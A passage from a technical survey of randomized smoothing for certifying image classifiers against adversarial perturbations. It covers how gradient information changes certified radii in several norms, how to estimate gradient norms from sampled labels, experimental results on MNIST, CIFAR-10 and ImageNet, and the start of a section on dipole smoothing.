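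In a small example of the lemma, four cells divide the space from left to right, each holding a quarter of the noise around x. After an attacker moves x to the right, the cells hold 5%, 15%, 25% and 55% of the noise. The certifier knows that p_A is 0.75, and may also know that blue is equally common on the left and on the right.

| Cell | Noise before | Noise after | Worst case, knowing only p_A | Worst case, also knowing the balance |
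|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 25% | 5% | blue | blue |
| Near left | 25% | 15% | blue | half blue |
| Near right | 25% | 25% | blue | blue |
| Far right | 25% | 55% | red | half blue |
| Probability of blue after the move | | | 45% | 65% |

The worst classifier consistent with the total alone puts all its red in the far right cell, so there is no certificate. Also using the balance rules that classifier out. The certifier now sets two numbers in the lemma, k₁ = 1.4 and k₂ = 0.8, which give one cutoff for the left half and another for the right. The probability of blue can't fall below 65%, so the same move is now certified without changing the classifier or the noise.

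### The argument that enough facts recover everything

Mohapatra and colleagues then ask what happens if the certifier keeps adding derivatives. Their answer is that the region becomes exact, and that the impossibility results no longer apply. The reasoning has four steps:

1. With Gaussian noise, the probability of blue has derivatives of every order at x, whatever f is.
2. Its Taylor series at x, the power series built from those derivatives, converges to the true probability at every other point, however distant. (Functions with a convergent Taylor series around each point are called analytic.)
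3. Two smoothed classifiers with identical derivatives at x are therefore the same function everywhere, so g is the only candidate left.
4. The certified region is then the exact set of perturbations under which blue keeps a probability above one half.

The first three steps are sound. For the second step, the paper expands the Gaussian density as a power series and integrates term by term. The ratio of successive terms in the bounding series is at most 2D/(σ√(k + 1)) at order k, where D is the largest distance to cover in any coordinate. This bound goes to zero as k grows, whatever the value of D. Gaussian noise is essential to this step. With uniform noise, no noisy copy of x leaves a cube around it, so the derivatives at x contain no information about the labels outside the cube, which affect the label probabilities as soon as x moves.

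The fourth step pools the other labels, so the method still abstains when blue leads without a majority, even if blue's probability is known exactly. In principle, this restriction is easy to lift. The same theorem applies to each label separately, so a certifier with all the derivatives for all the labels could determine where blue stops winning.

The impossibility results don't cover a certificate that uses measured derivatives, because they concern only guarantees that must hold for every classifier with a given label probability or a given lead. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* names further information about the base classifier as a way to avoid its theorem's limit.

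### Exact knowledge of a small region

Exact regions would not necessarily give large certified radii in every norm, although Mohapatra and colleagues infer that they would. If the true boundary is perpendicular to a diagonal at a distance of 0.84σ, the exact ℓ∞ radius is 0.84σ/√d, and complete knowledge of g cannot increase it.

The gain from knowing the boundary exactly depends on the boundary's orientation. For a flat boundary at distance R, the exact ℓ∞ radius is R divided by the ℓ1 norm of the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. If the label depends on a single pixel value, that norm is 1 and the exact radius is √d times the one certified from label counts. If the vector's entries are spread out like random Gaussian numbers, the norm is about 0.8√d and the exact radius is only 25% larger. A network that uses evidence from all over the picture is probably closer to the second case.

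### What a finite sample of labels can recover

The certifier also has to obtain these derivatives. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 first derivatives, 4.7 million distinct second derivatives and 4.8 billion distinct third derivatives. Mohapatra and colleagues stop at first derivatives and describe their method as a proof of concept.

Summing the whole Taylor series is equivalent to estimating the probability of blue at x + δ by a weighted average of the labels collected around x. Each label's weight is the density, at the sampled point, of noise centred at x + δ divided by the density of noise centred at x. This estimate is unbiased, but with n labels its variance can be as high as exp(‖δ‖²/σ²)/n. A standard error of one percentage point may take about 550,000 labels at a distance of 2σ, 81 million at 3σ and 7 × 10¹⁴ at 5σ. Sampling directly around x + δ would take far fewer labels for one particular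 δ, but a certificate has to cover every δ.

With a finite sample, the certifiable ℓ∞ radius is again limited to a multiple of 1/√d, whatever order of derivatives the certifier estimates. Suppose the certifier has 100,000 labels, all from Gaussian copies of x. Any classifier f can be modified to return red everywhere beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to a diagonal and 5.2σ from x. A noisy copy lands there with probability one in ten million, so in 99% of runs none does. In those runs, the modified classifier gives the same labels as f, so any derivatives estimated from them are the same too. Yet changing each pixel value of x by slightly more than 5.2σ/√d makes the modified classifier's smoothed version return red. A certifier that keeps its rate of false certificates at 0.1% can therefore certify a larger ℓ∞ radius than this in at most about 1.1% of runs, whatever f is.

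At σ = 0.5, the limit is 12 grey levels for a CIFAR-10 image and 1.7 for an ImageNet image. More labels raise it very slowly. Reaching 8 grey levels on ImageNet would take over 10³⁰ labels even at σ = 1. For p_A = 0.8, the label-count certificate gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.84σ/√d, so a certifier with 100,000 labels around x could at best increase its radius about sixfold. Exact derivatives might, in the best case, have increased it by a factor of 55 on CIFAR-10 and 388 on ImageNet.

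## How the gradient changes the size and shape of the certified region

Nobody can measure derivatives of every order from a finite sample, and both groups that took up the idea in 2020 used only the first derivatives of p_A. These form its gradient, a list of d slopes, one for each input value. For now, we assume that the certifier knows both p_A and this gradient exactly. Sampling error can only reduce the gains described below.

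### Slopes from a function that has none

The base classifier f has no useful gradient of its own. Its label stays constant almost everywhere and jumps at the boundaries, so its slope is either zero or undefined. The probability of blue under noise does have one, because x enters it only through the noise density φ_σ(z − x). The derivative of that density with respect to x is the same density multiplied by (z − x)/σ². Because z − x is the noise vector ε, this gives

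∇p_A(x) = E[ε · 1[f(x + ε) = blue]] / σ²

The certifier can compute the gradient from labels alone. It takes the noise vector of every noisy copy, replaces it with zero if the label wasn't blue, averages the results and divides by σ². *GREAT Score* (2023) gives this identity under the name Stein's lemma.

The gradient measures how lopsided the labels are around x. The noise vectors average to zero, so if the red copies lie mostly to the right, the blue ones must lie slightly to the left on average. The gradient points directly away from the average position of the non-blue copies.

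Suppose σ is 0.5 and 800 of 1,000 noisy copies are blue. The other 200 are red and lie, on average, 0.7 to the right of x. The gradient has length 0.2 × 0.7/0.25 = 0.56 and points left, so moving x to the right by 0.01 lowers the probability of blue by about 0.56 percentage points. If 100 of the red copies lay 0.7 to the right and the other 100 lay 0.7 to the left, p_A would still be 0.8, but the gradient would be zero.

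The slope of 0.56 is practically the steepest that p_A = 0.8 allows at this σ. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves the limit by swapping labels. Pick a direction and exchange some blue on its near side for an equal amount of red further along. The total amount of blue stays the same, but its average position moves forward, so the slope rises. No such swap is left once all the blue lies beyond a flat boundary. The longest possible gradient is therefore

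φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A))/σ

where φ(u) = exp(−u²/2)/√(2π) is the density of the standard normal distribution. For p_A = 0.8 this is 0.28/σ.

### From one boundary to two

When the certifier knows only p_A, the worst classifier has a single flat boundary between x and the attacker's target. If the gradient is shorter than the maximum, that classifier is inconsistent with the gradient, and the certifier has to find a new worst case. Mohapatra et al. and Levine et al. derived the same new worst case. In the steps below, all distances are in multiples of σ.

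1. Set up the axis and the share of blue h(t) as in the proof for p_A alone, with x at 0 and the attacker's target at r. Then ∫ h(t)φ(t) dt = p_A.

2. The gradient supplies a second fact, ∫ t h(t)φ(t) dt = σ × (slope along the axis). The slope is most negative when the attacker moves straight against the gradient, and the right-hand side is then −m, where m = σ‖∇p_A‖.

3. The density of the noise after the move, divided by its density before, is exp(rt − r²/2). By the generalized Neyman-Pearson lemma, the worst classifier returns blue wherever exp(rt − r²/2) < k₁ + k₂t, for two constants k₁ and k₂.

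4. The left side of this inequality is a curve that bends upwards, and the right side is a straight line. A line can cross such a curve at most twice, and it lies above the curve only between the crossings. The blue positions therefore form a single interval from a to b. In the full space, blue fills a slab between two parallel flat boundaries, with other labels on both sides.

5. The two facts determine the edges of the slab:

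   Φ(b) − Φ(a) = p_A

   φ(b) − φ(a) = m

6. After the move, blue has probability Φ(b − r) − Φ(a − r). The certified ℓ2 radius is R = σr for the r that makes this exactly one half.

(The second equation in step 5 follows Levine and colleagues. In the version that Mohapatra and colleagues print, the sign of the left side is reversed. With that sign, a flat boundary would get an unlimited radius.)

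If the attacker moves in any direction other than directly against the gradient, the slope along the path is less negative. More of the blue then lies ahead of x, so blue's share is larger after a move of the same length. The ℓ2 radius therefore depends on the gradient's length, not its direction.

The slab takes three forms as the gradient shrinks. Take p_A = 0.8:

- **Largest possible gradient.** The rear edge a lies infinitely far behind x, which leaves a half-space with its boundary at 0.84σ. The radius is 0.84σ, the same as without the gradient.
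- **Half the largest gradient.** The edges are at −1.68σ and 1.02σ. About 15% of the noise falls on other labels in front of x and about 5% on other labels behind it. The radius is 1.01σ.
- **Zero gradient.** The edges are at −1.28σ and 1.28σ, with 10% of the noise beyond each. The radius is 1.27σ.

A shorter gradient means some of the other labels must lie behind x, to balance those in front. Labels behind x barely help an attacker moving forward, so the radius grows.

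### How much the ℓ2 radius can gain

For any p_A, the certified radius is largest when the gradient is zero. The table compares this radius with the radius from p_A alone, both in multiples of σ.

| p_A | Radius from p_A alone | Radius if the gradient is zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 1.27 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.64 | 0.36 |
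| 0.99 | 2.33 | 2.58 | 0.25 |

The certified radius grows most, proportionally, for inputs with a narrow majority. The absolute gain peaks at about 0.46σ, when p_A is near 0.69, and shrinks as the vote approaches unanimity.

The gain is modest because a zero gradient is a weak constraint. Levine and colleagues point out that the gradient can be zero even when the other labels occupy only two regions, on opposite sides of x. An attacker can then move toward one region, which holds half of the other labels' probability. The radius is therefore close to the one a certifier would get from p_A alone if the other labels had only half their probability. For p_A = 0.8, this approximation gives 1.28σ, and the true radius is 1.27σ. For p_A = 0.6, it gives 0.84σ, but the true radius is 0.68σ because the opposite region is close enough to x that some noisy samples still land in it after the move.

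Levine and colleagues describe their theorem as a universal limit on curvature. For any f, the slope of p_A in a fixed direction can change by at most about 0.48/σ² per unit of distance, so a smoothed classifier that is level at x can't become steep immediately. With p_A = 0.8 and a zero gradient, blue's probability is still at least 79.1% after a move of 0.2σ. A certifier that knew only p_A could guarantee only 73.9%. The older limit on slope alone would allow a function that is level at x and falls at the full rate immediately beyond it. No smoothed classifier does this, and Levine and colleagues conclude that randomized smoothing cannot approximate every function that satisfies the slope limit.

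The calculation so far requires blue to keep a majority. A certifier who also knows the probabilities and gradients of the other labels can certify a larger radius by applying the theorem to "not red" to get an upper limit on red, and doing the same for each other rival. The certifier has to check every rival, because one with a lower probability than the runner-up can have a higher upper limit after a move. For example, if red has a probability of 15% and a zero gradient, while green has 12% and the steepest gradient possible, then after a move of 0.5σ red can have reached at most 20%, but green can have reached 25%. Levine and colleagues don't claim that the resulting radius is tight, since a single classifier may not be able to produce the worst case for every label at once.

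### The region in every direction

For the ℓ2 norm, the attacker's best direction is directly against the gradient. To find the whole certified region, the certifier has to repeat the calculation for every other direction, as in the main theorem of Mohapatra and colleagues.

Let the attacker move x by a distance r in a direction v. The gradient splits into a part along v and a part perpendicular to it. Write t for the position along v, and s for the position along the perpendicular part. The slope is zero in all remaining directions, and Mohapatra and colleagues show that these drop out. The worst classifier returns blue wherever

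exp(rt − r²/2) < k₁ + k₂t + k₃s

The boundary is now a curve in the plane of t and s. At each position t, blue occupies all s above some level, so its share there is Φ(c(t)), where

c(t) = c₀ + c₁t + c₂exp(rt)

Three facts determine the three constants:

∫ φ(t)Φ(c(t)) dt = p_A

∫ t φ(t)Φ(c(t)) dt = σ × (gradient along v)

∫ φ(t)φ(c(t)) dt = σ × (length of the gradient's perpendicular part)

After the move, blue has probability ∫ φ(t − r)Φ(c(t)) dt, and the perturbation is in the certified region if this exceeds one half. These equations have no closed-form solution, but a computer can solve them numerically, and the amount of computation doesn't grow with the size of the image. When v points directly opposite the gradient, the perpendicular part is zero and the curved boundary becomes the two flat walls of the slab.

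The equations depend only on p_A, the length of the gradient and the angle between v and the gradient, so the region is rotationally symmetric about the gradient. Solving them with p_A = 0.8 gives the distances below, again in multiples of σ.

| Length of the gradient, as a share of the maximum | Against the gradient | At right angles to it | Along the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
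| 50% | 1.01 | 1.35 | 1.67 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 1.73 | 2.42 |
| 100% | 0.84 | unlimited | unlimited |

Without gradient information, every entry would be 0.84. When the gradient is zero, the region is still a ball, but a larger one. As the gradient grows, the region becomes egg-shaped, with x near one end, and at the maximum gradient it becomes a half-space.

A steep gradient enlarges the certified region without limit but does not increase the ℓ2 radius. That radius is the distance to the nearest point on the region's edge, which always lies in the direction opposite the gradient. A certifier who knows only p_A must allow for the steepest possible drop in every direction. If the measured gradient has its maximum length, the drop is that steep in one direction, so the nearest point stays where it was, but every other direction is safer than the certifier had to assume. A gradient of zero rules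 out the steepest drop in every direction, so the nearest point moves outward, but no direction becomes completely safe.

The region also grows towards a half-space very slowly as the gradient increases. At 99% of the maximum gradient, it extends only about 3.2σ in its longest direction. It comes close to a half-space only when the boundary is almost perfectly flat over the whole area where the noise falls.

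### Fitting balls into the egg

To turn the region into certified radii for other norms, Mohapatra and colleagues prove two properties.

First, the certified region is convex. For each target point, the worst classifier's blue area is convex because it is the set of points where an upward-bending function stays below a linear one. The probability that a point lands in this area after Gaussian noise is added therefore has convex level sets. The certified region is the intersection of these sets over all targets, and an intersection of convex sets is convex.

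The certified distance also never increases as the direction turns away from the gradient. In the worst-case classifier for any given direction, the blue lies on the side the gradient points towards. Turning the attacker's path further from the gradient therefore lowers blue's probability for that classifier, and the minimum over all classifiers is no higher.

Because the region is convex, a ball with corners lies inside it if all the corners do. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the ℓ1 ball has 6,144 corners, each of which changes a single value. The ℓ∞ ball has 2^3072 corners, each of which changes every value by the same amount, up or down. The second property means the certifier needs to check only the corner at the widest angle to the gradient, because if that corner lies inside the region, all the others do too.

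For the ℓ1 norm, the worst corner changes only the value with the largest slope, and the gradient's component in that direction is −‖∇p_A‖∞, where ‖∇p_A‖∞ is the largest absolute entry. For the ℓ∞ norm, the worst corner changes every value against its own slope, and the component is −‖∇p_A‖₁/√d, where ‖∇p_A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries. In both cases the certifier puts the component into the three equations and solves for the distance. For ℓ∞, the certifier must then divide this distance by √d to get the change per value, a step the printed corollary omits.

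The next table gives the results for a CIFAR-10 image with p_A = 0.8, in multiples of σ. "Spread" means all 3,072 values have slopes of the same size, and "concentrated" means only one has a nonzero slope.

| What the certifier knows | ℓ1 radius | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_A only | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.015 |
| Gradient is zero | 1.27 | 1.27 | 0.023 |
| Half the maximum, spread | about 1.35 | 1.01 | 0.018 |
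| Half the maximum, concentrated | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.024 |
| Maximum, spread | 46.6 | 0.84 | 0.015 |
| Maximum, concentrated | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A spread gradient helps most against ℓ1 attacks, because changing a single input value moves the image almost at right angles to the gradient, where the region is wide. An ℓ∞ attacker can line up all 3,072 changes against the gradient, so the ℓ∞ radius grows only in step with the ℓ2 radius. With a concentrated gradient, the ℓ∞ radius gains most and the ℓ1 radius grows only in step with the ℓ2 radius. For image networks, the rows for a spread gradient are probably closer to practice, although the value of 46.6 requires a perfectly flat boundary and would fall to at most 3.2 at 99% of the maximum.

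An attacker may also be limited to changing part of the image, such as its red channel or a patch of pixels. Mohapatra and colleagues project the gradient onto the allowed changes. In the ℓ2 case, the most dangerous allowed direction is opposite to the projected gradient, and the rest of the gradient counts as the perpendicular part. A certifier who knows only p_A gains nothing from the restriction, because the certified ball has the same radius in every direction. If f has a flat boundary that depends equally on all three colours, using the gradient raises the red-channel radius from 0.84σ to 0.84σ × √3, or 1.46σ.

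These radii can all be computed without knowing every slope. The ℓ2 radius depends on the gradient's length. The other three depend on that length and one more quantity, which is the gradient's largest entry for the ℓ1 radius, the sum of its absolute entries for the ℓ∞ radius, and the length of its red part for the red-channel radius. Some of these quantities are far easier to estimate from labels than others.

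### A negative result and a larger region

The two groups drew nearly opposite lessons. Levine and colleagues call their finding a fundamental negative result. The slab is a classifier with exactly the measured p_A and gradient length, and its smoothed label changes just beyond the certified radius. So no proof can get a larger ℓ2 radius from these two numbers when blue needs a majority. The gain never exceeds 0.46σ. They suggest that the finding should guide, or limit, further research into such certificates.

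Mohapatra and colleagues present the same mathematics as a way to certify much larger regions. Uniform noise gives good ℓ1 radii but poor ℓ2 radii, so without the gradient, a certifier who wants both would need two smoothed classifiers. With the gradient, one Gaussian-smoothed classifier keeps its ℓ2 guarantee and gets better guarantees in other norms.

The disagreement is about whether knowing the gradient's direction helps the certifier. Levine and colleagues write that it doesn't, which is correct for the ℓ2 norm, because an ℓ2 attacker can move straight against the gradient wherever it points. An attacker limited to one pixel value or one colour channel usually can't, so in that case the direction determines how much the certifier gains.

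Later papers mostly agree with Levine and colleagues. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) describes the practical improvement as marginal in the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, which fits the rows for a spread gradient. That description omits ℓ1, where those rows show the largest gain. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) reports both readings. Researchers have since applied the idea to models that predict a number instead of a class. In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, Zhang and Frank (2026) tested several certificates on predicting how far a handwritten digit has been rotated. Those that used the gradient were significantly tighter than α-smoothing, the leading earlier method.

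The negative result covers only what a certifier can do with p_A and the gradient. For the classifier that returns blue inside a large ball around a CIFAR-10 image, with p_A = 0.8, the gradient is zero and the certified radius rises to 1.27σ, still far below the true radius of about 8σ. P_A and the gradient don't distinguish the ball from a slab, but second derivatives easily would, since p_A curves downward at about 0.45/σ² across the slab and only about 0.007/σ² in each direction around the centre of the ball. However, *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* notes that information beyond the gradient is hard to use and that no certificate had yet used it.

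## Estimating the gradient from labels, and what the experiments found

In practice, the certifier has to estimate p_A and its gradient from noise vectors and the labels f returned for them. p_A is a single number, but the gradient has as many entries as the image.

### Too many slopes to measure

With p_A = 0.8, the gradient's length is at most 0.28/σ. If a gradient of that length is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each slope is about 0.005/σ. After 100,000 labels, the random error in each estimated slope is about 0.003/σ. Together, these errors form a vector more than half as long as the longest possible gradient. A certifier who bounds every slope separately must also divide the failure probability by 3,072, which widens each bound.

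Mohapatra and colleagues say a usable estimate of the whole gradient vector takes 10 billion samples for CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion for ImageNet. At the speed of Cohen and colleagues' certifier, collecting them would take about 17 days for one CIFAR-10 image and 35 years for one ImageNet image. These figures seem to assume high accuracy. By the same paper's error formulas, that many samples would determine each component of the gradient to within about 1% if the gradient were spread evenly across them. If the certifier accepts an error vector a tenth as long as the longest possible gradient, about a million samples are enough for CIFAR-10 and 48 million for ImageNet, which is still far more than the usual 100,000.

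Access to the weights wouldn't solve the problem. Even if f returned smooth scores instead of hard labels, its slopes at the sampled points could misrepresent the average slope. In an example from Levine and colleagues, the slope at each of N samples is 2N with probability 1/(2N) and zero otherwise. The average slope is 1, but in about 61% of runs the slope is zero at every sample.

### Measuring the length without the direction

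The certified radii depend only on a few norms of the gradient, and the ℓ2 radius needs only its length. Averaging the noise vectors as before and measuring the result overestimates this length, because random errors make the average longer. On ImageNet with 100,000 labels, the estimated length for an input whose true gradient is zero would be more than twice the maximum possible for p_A = 0.8.

Both groups avoid this bias by multiplying independent estimates instead of squaring one. Suppose the true slope is 0.1 and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.3 too high or 0.3 too low, giving 0.4 or −0.2. Their squares, 0.16 and 0.04, average 0.10, which is ten times the true square of 0.01. The product of two independent estimates is 0.16, −0.08, −0.08 or 0.04 with equal probability, and these average 0.01.

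Mohapatra and colleagues apply the same idea to vectors:

1. Multiply the noise vector of each noisy copy by ½ if the label is blue and by −½ if it isn't.
2. Split the results into two groups and average each group separately. Call the averages X and Y.
3. Take the dot product X·Y, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the products.
4. Divide by σ⁴ to get an estimate of the squared length of the gradient.

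Using ½ and −½ instead of 1 and 0 doesn't change the expected result, because the noise averages to zero. But it reduces the variance of each entry from about 0.8σ² to 0.25σ² when p_A = 0.8.

Write β for σ²∇p_A, the true value that both averages estimate, and e and e′ for their errors. Then

X·Y = ‖β‖² + β·(e + e′) + e·e′

The last two terms average to zero, so the estimate is unbiased. The last term is also small in high dimensions, where two independent random vectors are nearly perpendicular. In 3,072 dimensions, e·e′ is typically about 2% of the product of the two errors' lengths.

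### Why one estimator needs far fewer labels

Levine and colleagues use the same identity but take the products before averaging. They draw noisy copies in pairs, record the dot product of the two noise vectors if both labels are blue and zero otherwise, and average the results. With 200,000 labels, this gives 100,000 products. Mohapatra and colleagues average within two groups of copies first, then take the dot product of the two averages, which equals the average of every possible product between the groups. The same 200,000 labels therefore give 10 billion products. These aren't all independent, but their random errors cancel far better.

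The error bounds show the difference. With n pairs, Levine and colleagues allow for an error in ‖β‖² of

4σ²√(d ln(1/α)/n)

With groups of n₁ and n₂ samples, Mohapatra and colleagues allow for an error in X·Y, apart from the β·(e + e′) term, of

0.73σ²√(d ln(2/α)/(n₁n₂))

A separate allowance covers β·(e + e′), which doesn't grow with d. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy therefore grows in proportion to d in the first method and roughly to √d in the second. Halving the upper bound on a level input's gradient takes 16 times as many labels with the first method and four times with the second. Levine and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the other group's estimator is tighter.

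The table applies the two papers' bounds to an input with p_A = 0.8 and a gradient of zero. It gives the approximate number of labels a certifier needs to show that the gradient is at most half its maximum length, with a failure probability of 0.0005.

| Input | Numbers per input (d) | Levine and colleagues | Mohapatra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit shrunk to 7 by 7 | 49 | 31 million | 5,400 |
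| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 1.9 billion | 18,000 |
| ImageNet image | 150,528 | 95 billion | 97,000 |

Mohapatra and colleagues' proof for the second method drops a factor of two when bounding e·e′, so the constant 0.73 should be about 0.87. The correction raises the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet counts in the last column by less than a fifth. The printed bound is probably still safe in practice, because the proof also overstates the variance of the errors by more than a factor of two. The paper's summary of its estimators omits the division by σ², so if σ is below 1, anyone who copies the formulas as printed will underestimate the gradient and may issue false certificates.

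### Upper bounds, lower bounds, or both

For the ℓ2 radius, the certifier needs a lower bound on p_A and an upper bound on the gradient's length, because the radius shrinks as the gradient grows. Levine and colleagues call for a lower bound on the length in one sentence of their paper, but their theorem and algorithm use an upper bound.

Computing the ℓ1 radius requires an upper bound on the gradient's largest entry and a lower bound on its total length. The length matters because a longer gradient with the same largest entry gives a larger radius. Certifying against an attack on the red channel requires an upper bound on the length of the gradient's red part and a lower bound on the total length. On CIFAR-10, the red part has only 1,024 entries, which makes it easier to estimate.

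X·Y gives both the upper and lower bounds on the gradient's length. For a CIFAR-10 input with p_A = 0.8 and a gradient half the maximum length, 200,000 labels are typically enough to bound the length between 46% and 54% of the maximum.

The gradient's largest entry in absolute value, its ℓ∞ norm, is even easier to estimate, because the error margin grows only with the square root of the logarithm of d. Most of the gain in the ℓ1 radius comes from this norm. If the gradient in the last example is spread evenly over the image, an upper bound on the largest entry alone, estimated from 100,000 labels, raises the certified ℓ1 radius from about 0.83σ to 1.2σ. Knowing the gradient exactly would give 1.35σ.

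When the certifier has bounds instead of exact values, it also has to check the solution of the three equations. A lower bound on the slope in the attacker's direction is safe to use only if its multiplier in the generalized Neyman-Pearson lemma is positive. If the multiplier is negative, Mohapatra and colleagues drop that bound and solve the problem again with the remaining two constraints, which gives a smaller but valid result.

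### Why the ℓ∞ certificate stays out of reach

Computing the ℓ∞ radius requires an upper bound on the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, which is the sum of the absolute slopes. The dot product doesn't help here. Once absolute values are taken, an error in either direction makes a slope of zero look positive, and 3,072 such errors add up.

Mohapatra and colleagues bound the sum by considering every combination of signs the slopes could have. With d slopes there are 2^d combinations, so the number of samples needed again grows in proportion to d. At p_A = 0.8, the error margin for a CIFAR-10 image is 41% of the largest possible sum with 200,000 labels and 9% with 4 million. For an ImageNet image, even 1.25 million labels leave a margin larger than the largest possible sum, and reducing it to 9% would take about 200 million.

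A certifier can avoid measuring the sum of the slopes' absolute values, because it is never more than √d times the gradient's length. Mohapatra and colleagues fall back on this bound, which gives an ℓ∞ radius equal to the ℓ2 radius divided by √d. They hope a better estimator of the sum will give larger gains, but the fallback is already close to the best available when the gradient is spread over the whole picture. If the slopes vary like random Gaussian numbers, with p_A = 0.8 and a gradient half the maximum length, knowing the sum exactly would increase the ℓ∞ radius by only about 5% to 10%.

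### When more information makes the result worse

The certifier can use the same labels to estimate p_A and the gradient but has to divide α between the two estimates. Levine and colleagues give half to each. Splitting α slightly lowers the bound on p_A, so the certificate improves only if the gradient estimate more than makes up for that loss.

With few labels, measuring the gradient may not improve the certificate. On a 7 by 7 image, Levine and colleagues' bound after 100,000 labels allows a gradient longer than any smoothed classifier can have, even if the true gradient is zero. The measurement then contributes nothing but still uses half of α. If 99 of 100 votes are blue, halving α from 0.001 to 0.0005 reduces the radius by about 3%. With 100,000 votes the loss is usually below 1%, but an input whose majority was barely large enough to certify can lose its certificate.

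The certifier can't go back to using the full α for p_A after seeing that the gradient didn't help, but it can divide α unequally in advance. The gradient's error bounds depend on its share of α only through a logarithm, so giving the gradient a tenth of α loosens those bounds slightly and leaves nine tenths for p_A.

### Levine and colleagues' tests on tiny images

Because their estimator scales poorly, Levine and colleagues tested this certificate on MNIST digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. They set α to 0.001 and compared the new radius with the ordinary one for each of 1,000 test images, using the same number of samples for both: 100,000, 1 million, 10 million or 100 million per image. Radii didn't grow significantly until 10 million samples.

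Their error bound predicts roughly this result. For a level input with p_A = 0.8, it gives no useful limit on the gradient after 1 million samples. After 10 million, the limit is 66% of the maximum gradient, which raises the ℓ2 radius by about 12%. After 100 million, the limit is 37% and the gain about 27%, compared with 51% if the certifier knew the gradient exactly. Based on the figures in the table, the other group's estimator would probably have shown gains on these images with 100,000 samples or fewer.

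Levine and colleagues also reduced each digit to ten numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images vary most. The certificate then helped slightly at 1 million samples. The gains were smaller with less noise. At σ = 0.12, more images had p_A close to 1, where the gradient adds little to the radius. Most of the benefit went to images with small certificates. Some large certificates shrank, typically by less than 1%.

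A two-dimensional test on the Swiss Roll dataset, whose two classes wind around each other in spirals, shows what the gradient can add when sampling error hardly matters. With 100 million samples per point, most radii grew only marginally, because the two classes' ordinary certified regions already nearly touched in many places. The gains were clearest in the middle of the blue class, where red points lie on several sides and the probability of blue is nearly flat.

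### Mohapatra and colleagues' tests on photographs

Mohapatra and colleagues worked with full-size images. They reused Cohen and colleagues' trained models, so any gain came from the certificate, not better training. For both the old and new certificates, they set α to 0.001 and used 200,000 samples per image on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million on ImageNet. At Cohen and colleagues' speed, this sampling would take 30 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 23 minutes per ImageNet image. The CIFAR-10 plots show the highest certified accuracy at each radius among noise levels of 0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

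On both datasets, certified accuracy rose only slightly for the ℓ2 norm but substantially for the ℓ1 norm and for ℓ2 attacks on the red channel. The ℓ∞ experiments increased the number of samples to 4 million and covered only CIFAR-10, where the improvement was small. The paper describes this as an advance on the best ℓ∞ radius that existing methods can give, but Gaussian noise is optimal for that norm only up to a constant factor.

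Sampling error alone doesn't explain the small ℓ2 gains. At p_A = 0.8, for an input whose true gradient is zero, these sample sizes can give an upper bound on the gradient of about 15% of the maximum, which is tight enough to capture most of the possible gain. If the gradients had been close to zero, the ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii would have grown by similar amounts. The large ℓ1 gain with almost no ℓ2 gain suggests that many of the gradients were large and spread over many pixels, as they would be if the decision boundary were nearly flat around x.

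Sampling error matters more at large radii. On ImageNet, most of the improvement came at small radii, which Mohapatra and colleagues partly attribute to the width of their estimates. The largest possible gradient shrinks as p_A approaches 1, but the error margin doesn't. At p_A = 0.99, the maximum is only 0.027/σ. Even when the true gradient is zero, the upper bound estimated from labels is about 0.04/σ with either sample size, so it doesn't narrow the range of possible gradients. Showing that such a gradient is at most half the maximum would take about 2 million labels on CIFAR-10 and 11 million on ImageNet.

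To estimate how more samples would help, Mohapatra and colleagues recalculated the error margins from their runs with 1.25 million samples for other sample sizes, up to 6.4 million. With more samples, the ℓ1 gains extended to larger radii, but not to the largest. These projections assume that the observed averages would have stayed the same.

Part of this limit comes from the estimator. When 99% of the labels are blue, nearly all the vectors it averages are noise from blue copies. A certifier could estimate the same gradient by averaging only the vectors of the non-blue copies and reversing the sign. At p_A = 0.99, this reduces the variance of each entry by a factor of about 25. Neither group tried it, and it would need its own error bound.

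Against ℓ1 attacks alone, the new certificate didn't beat the best existing results, which came from models smoothed with uniform noise. Mohapatra and colleagues claim only the best joint performance for a single model that has to withstand both ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks.

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* judged the ℓ2 gains marginal, especially on ImageNet, and called the number of samples excessive. It assessed the gains from the curves that Mohapatra and colleagues had published rather than rerunning the experiment, because their code wasn't yet public. No independent replication or newer estimator of the gradient's norms has been found.

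## Paired samples and a second noise distribution

To use the gradient, a certifier has to estimate its length or some other norm of thousands of slopes, and the error grows with the size of the image. A single probability is easier to estimate, because the Clopper-Pearson bound is as accurate for an image with 150,000 numbers as for one with ten. Two methods therefore measure one more probability, chosen to give information about where f returns labels other than blue. Below, an "error" is a noisy copy that f gives one of those other labels.

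### Querying opposite points

Levine and colleagues call their method Gaussian dipole smoothing. For each noise vector ε, the certifier queries x + ε and also x − ε, the point directly opposite. Two probabilities describe the answers:

- p_both is the probability that both copies are blue.
- p_one is the probability that x + ε is blue and x − ε is not.

Together they add up to p_A. If many errors have another error opposite them, an attacker who moves x towards some errors moves it away from others. The certifier can then rule out the single flat boundary, which has all its errors on one side. After a move of length r, the probability of blue is at least

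Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_one) − r/σ) + Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 + p_both)/2) − r/σ) − Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 − p_both)/2) − r/σ)

The proof finds the worst arrangement of two kinds of blue points:

1. Blue points whose opposite point is not blue can all lie on one side of x. The worst arrangement puts them as far behind x as possible, beyond a flat boundary. This gives the first term.
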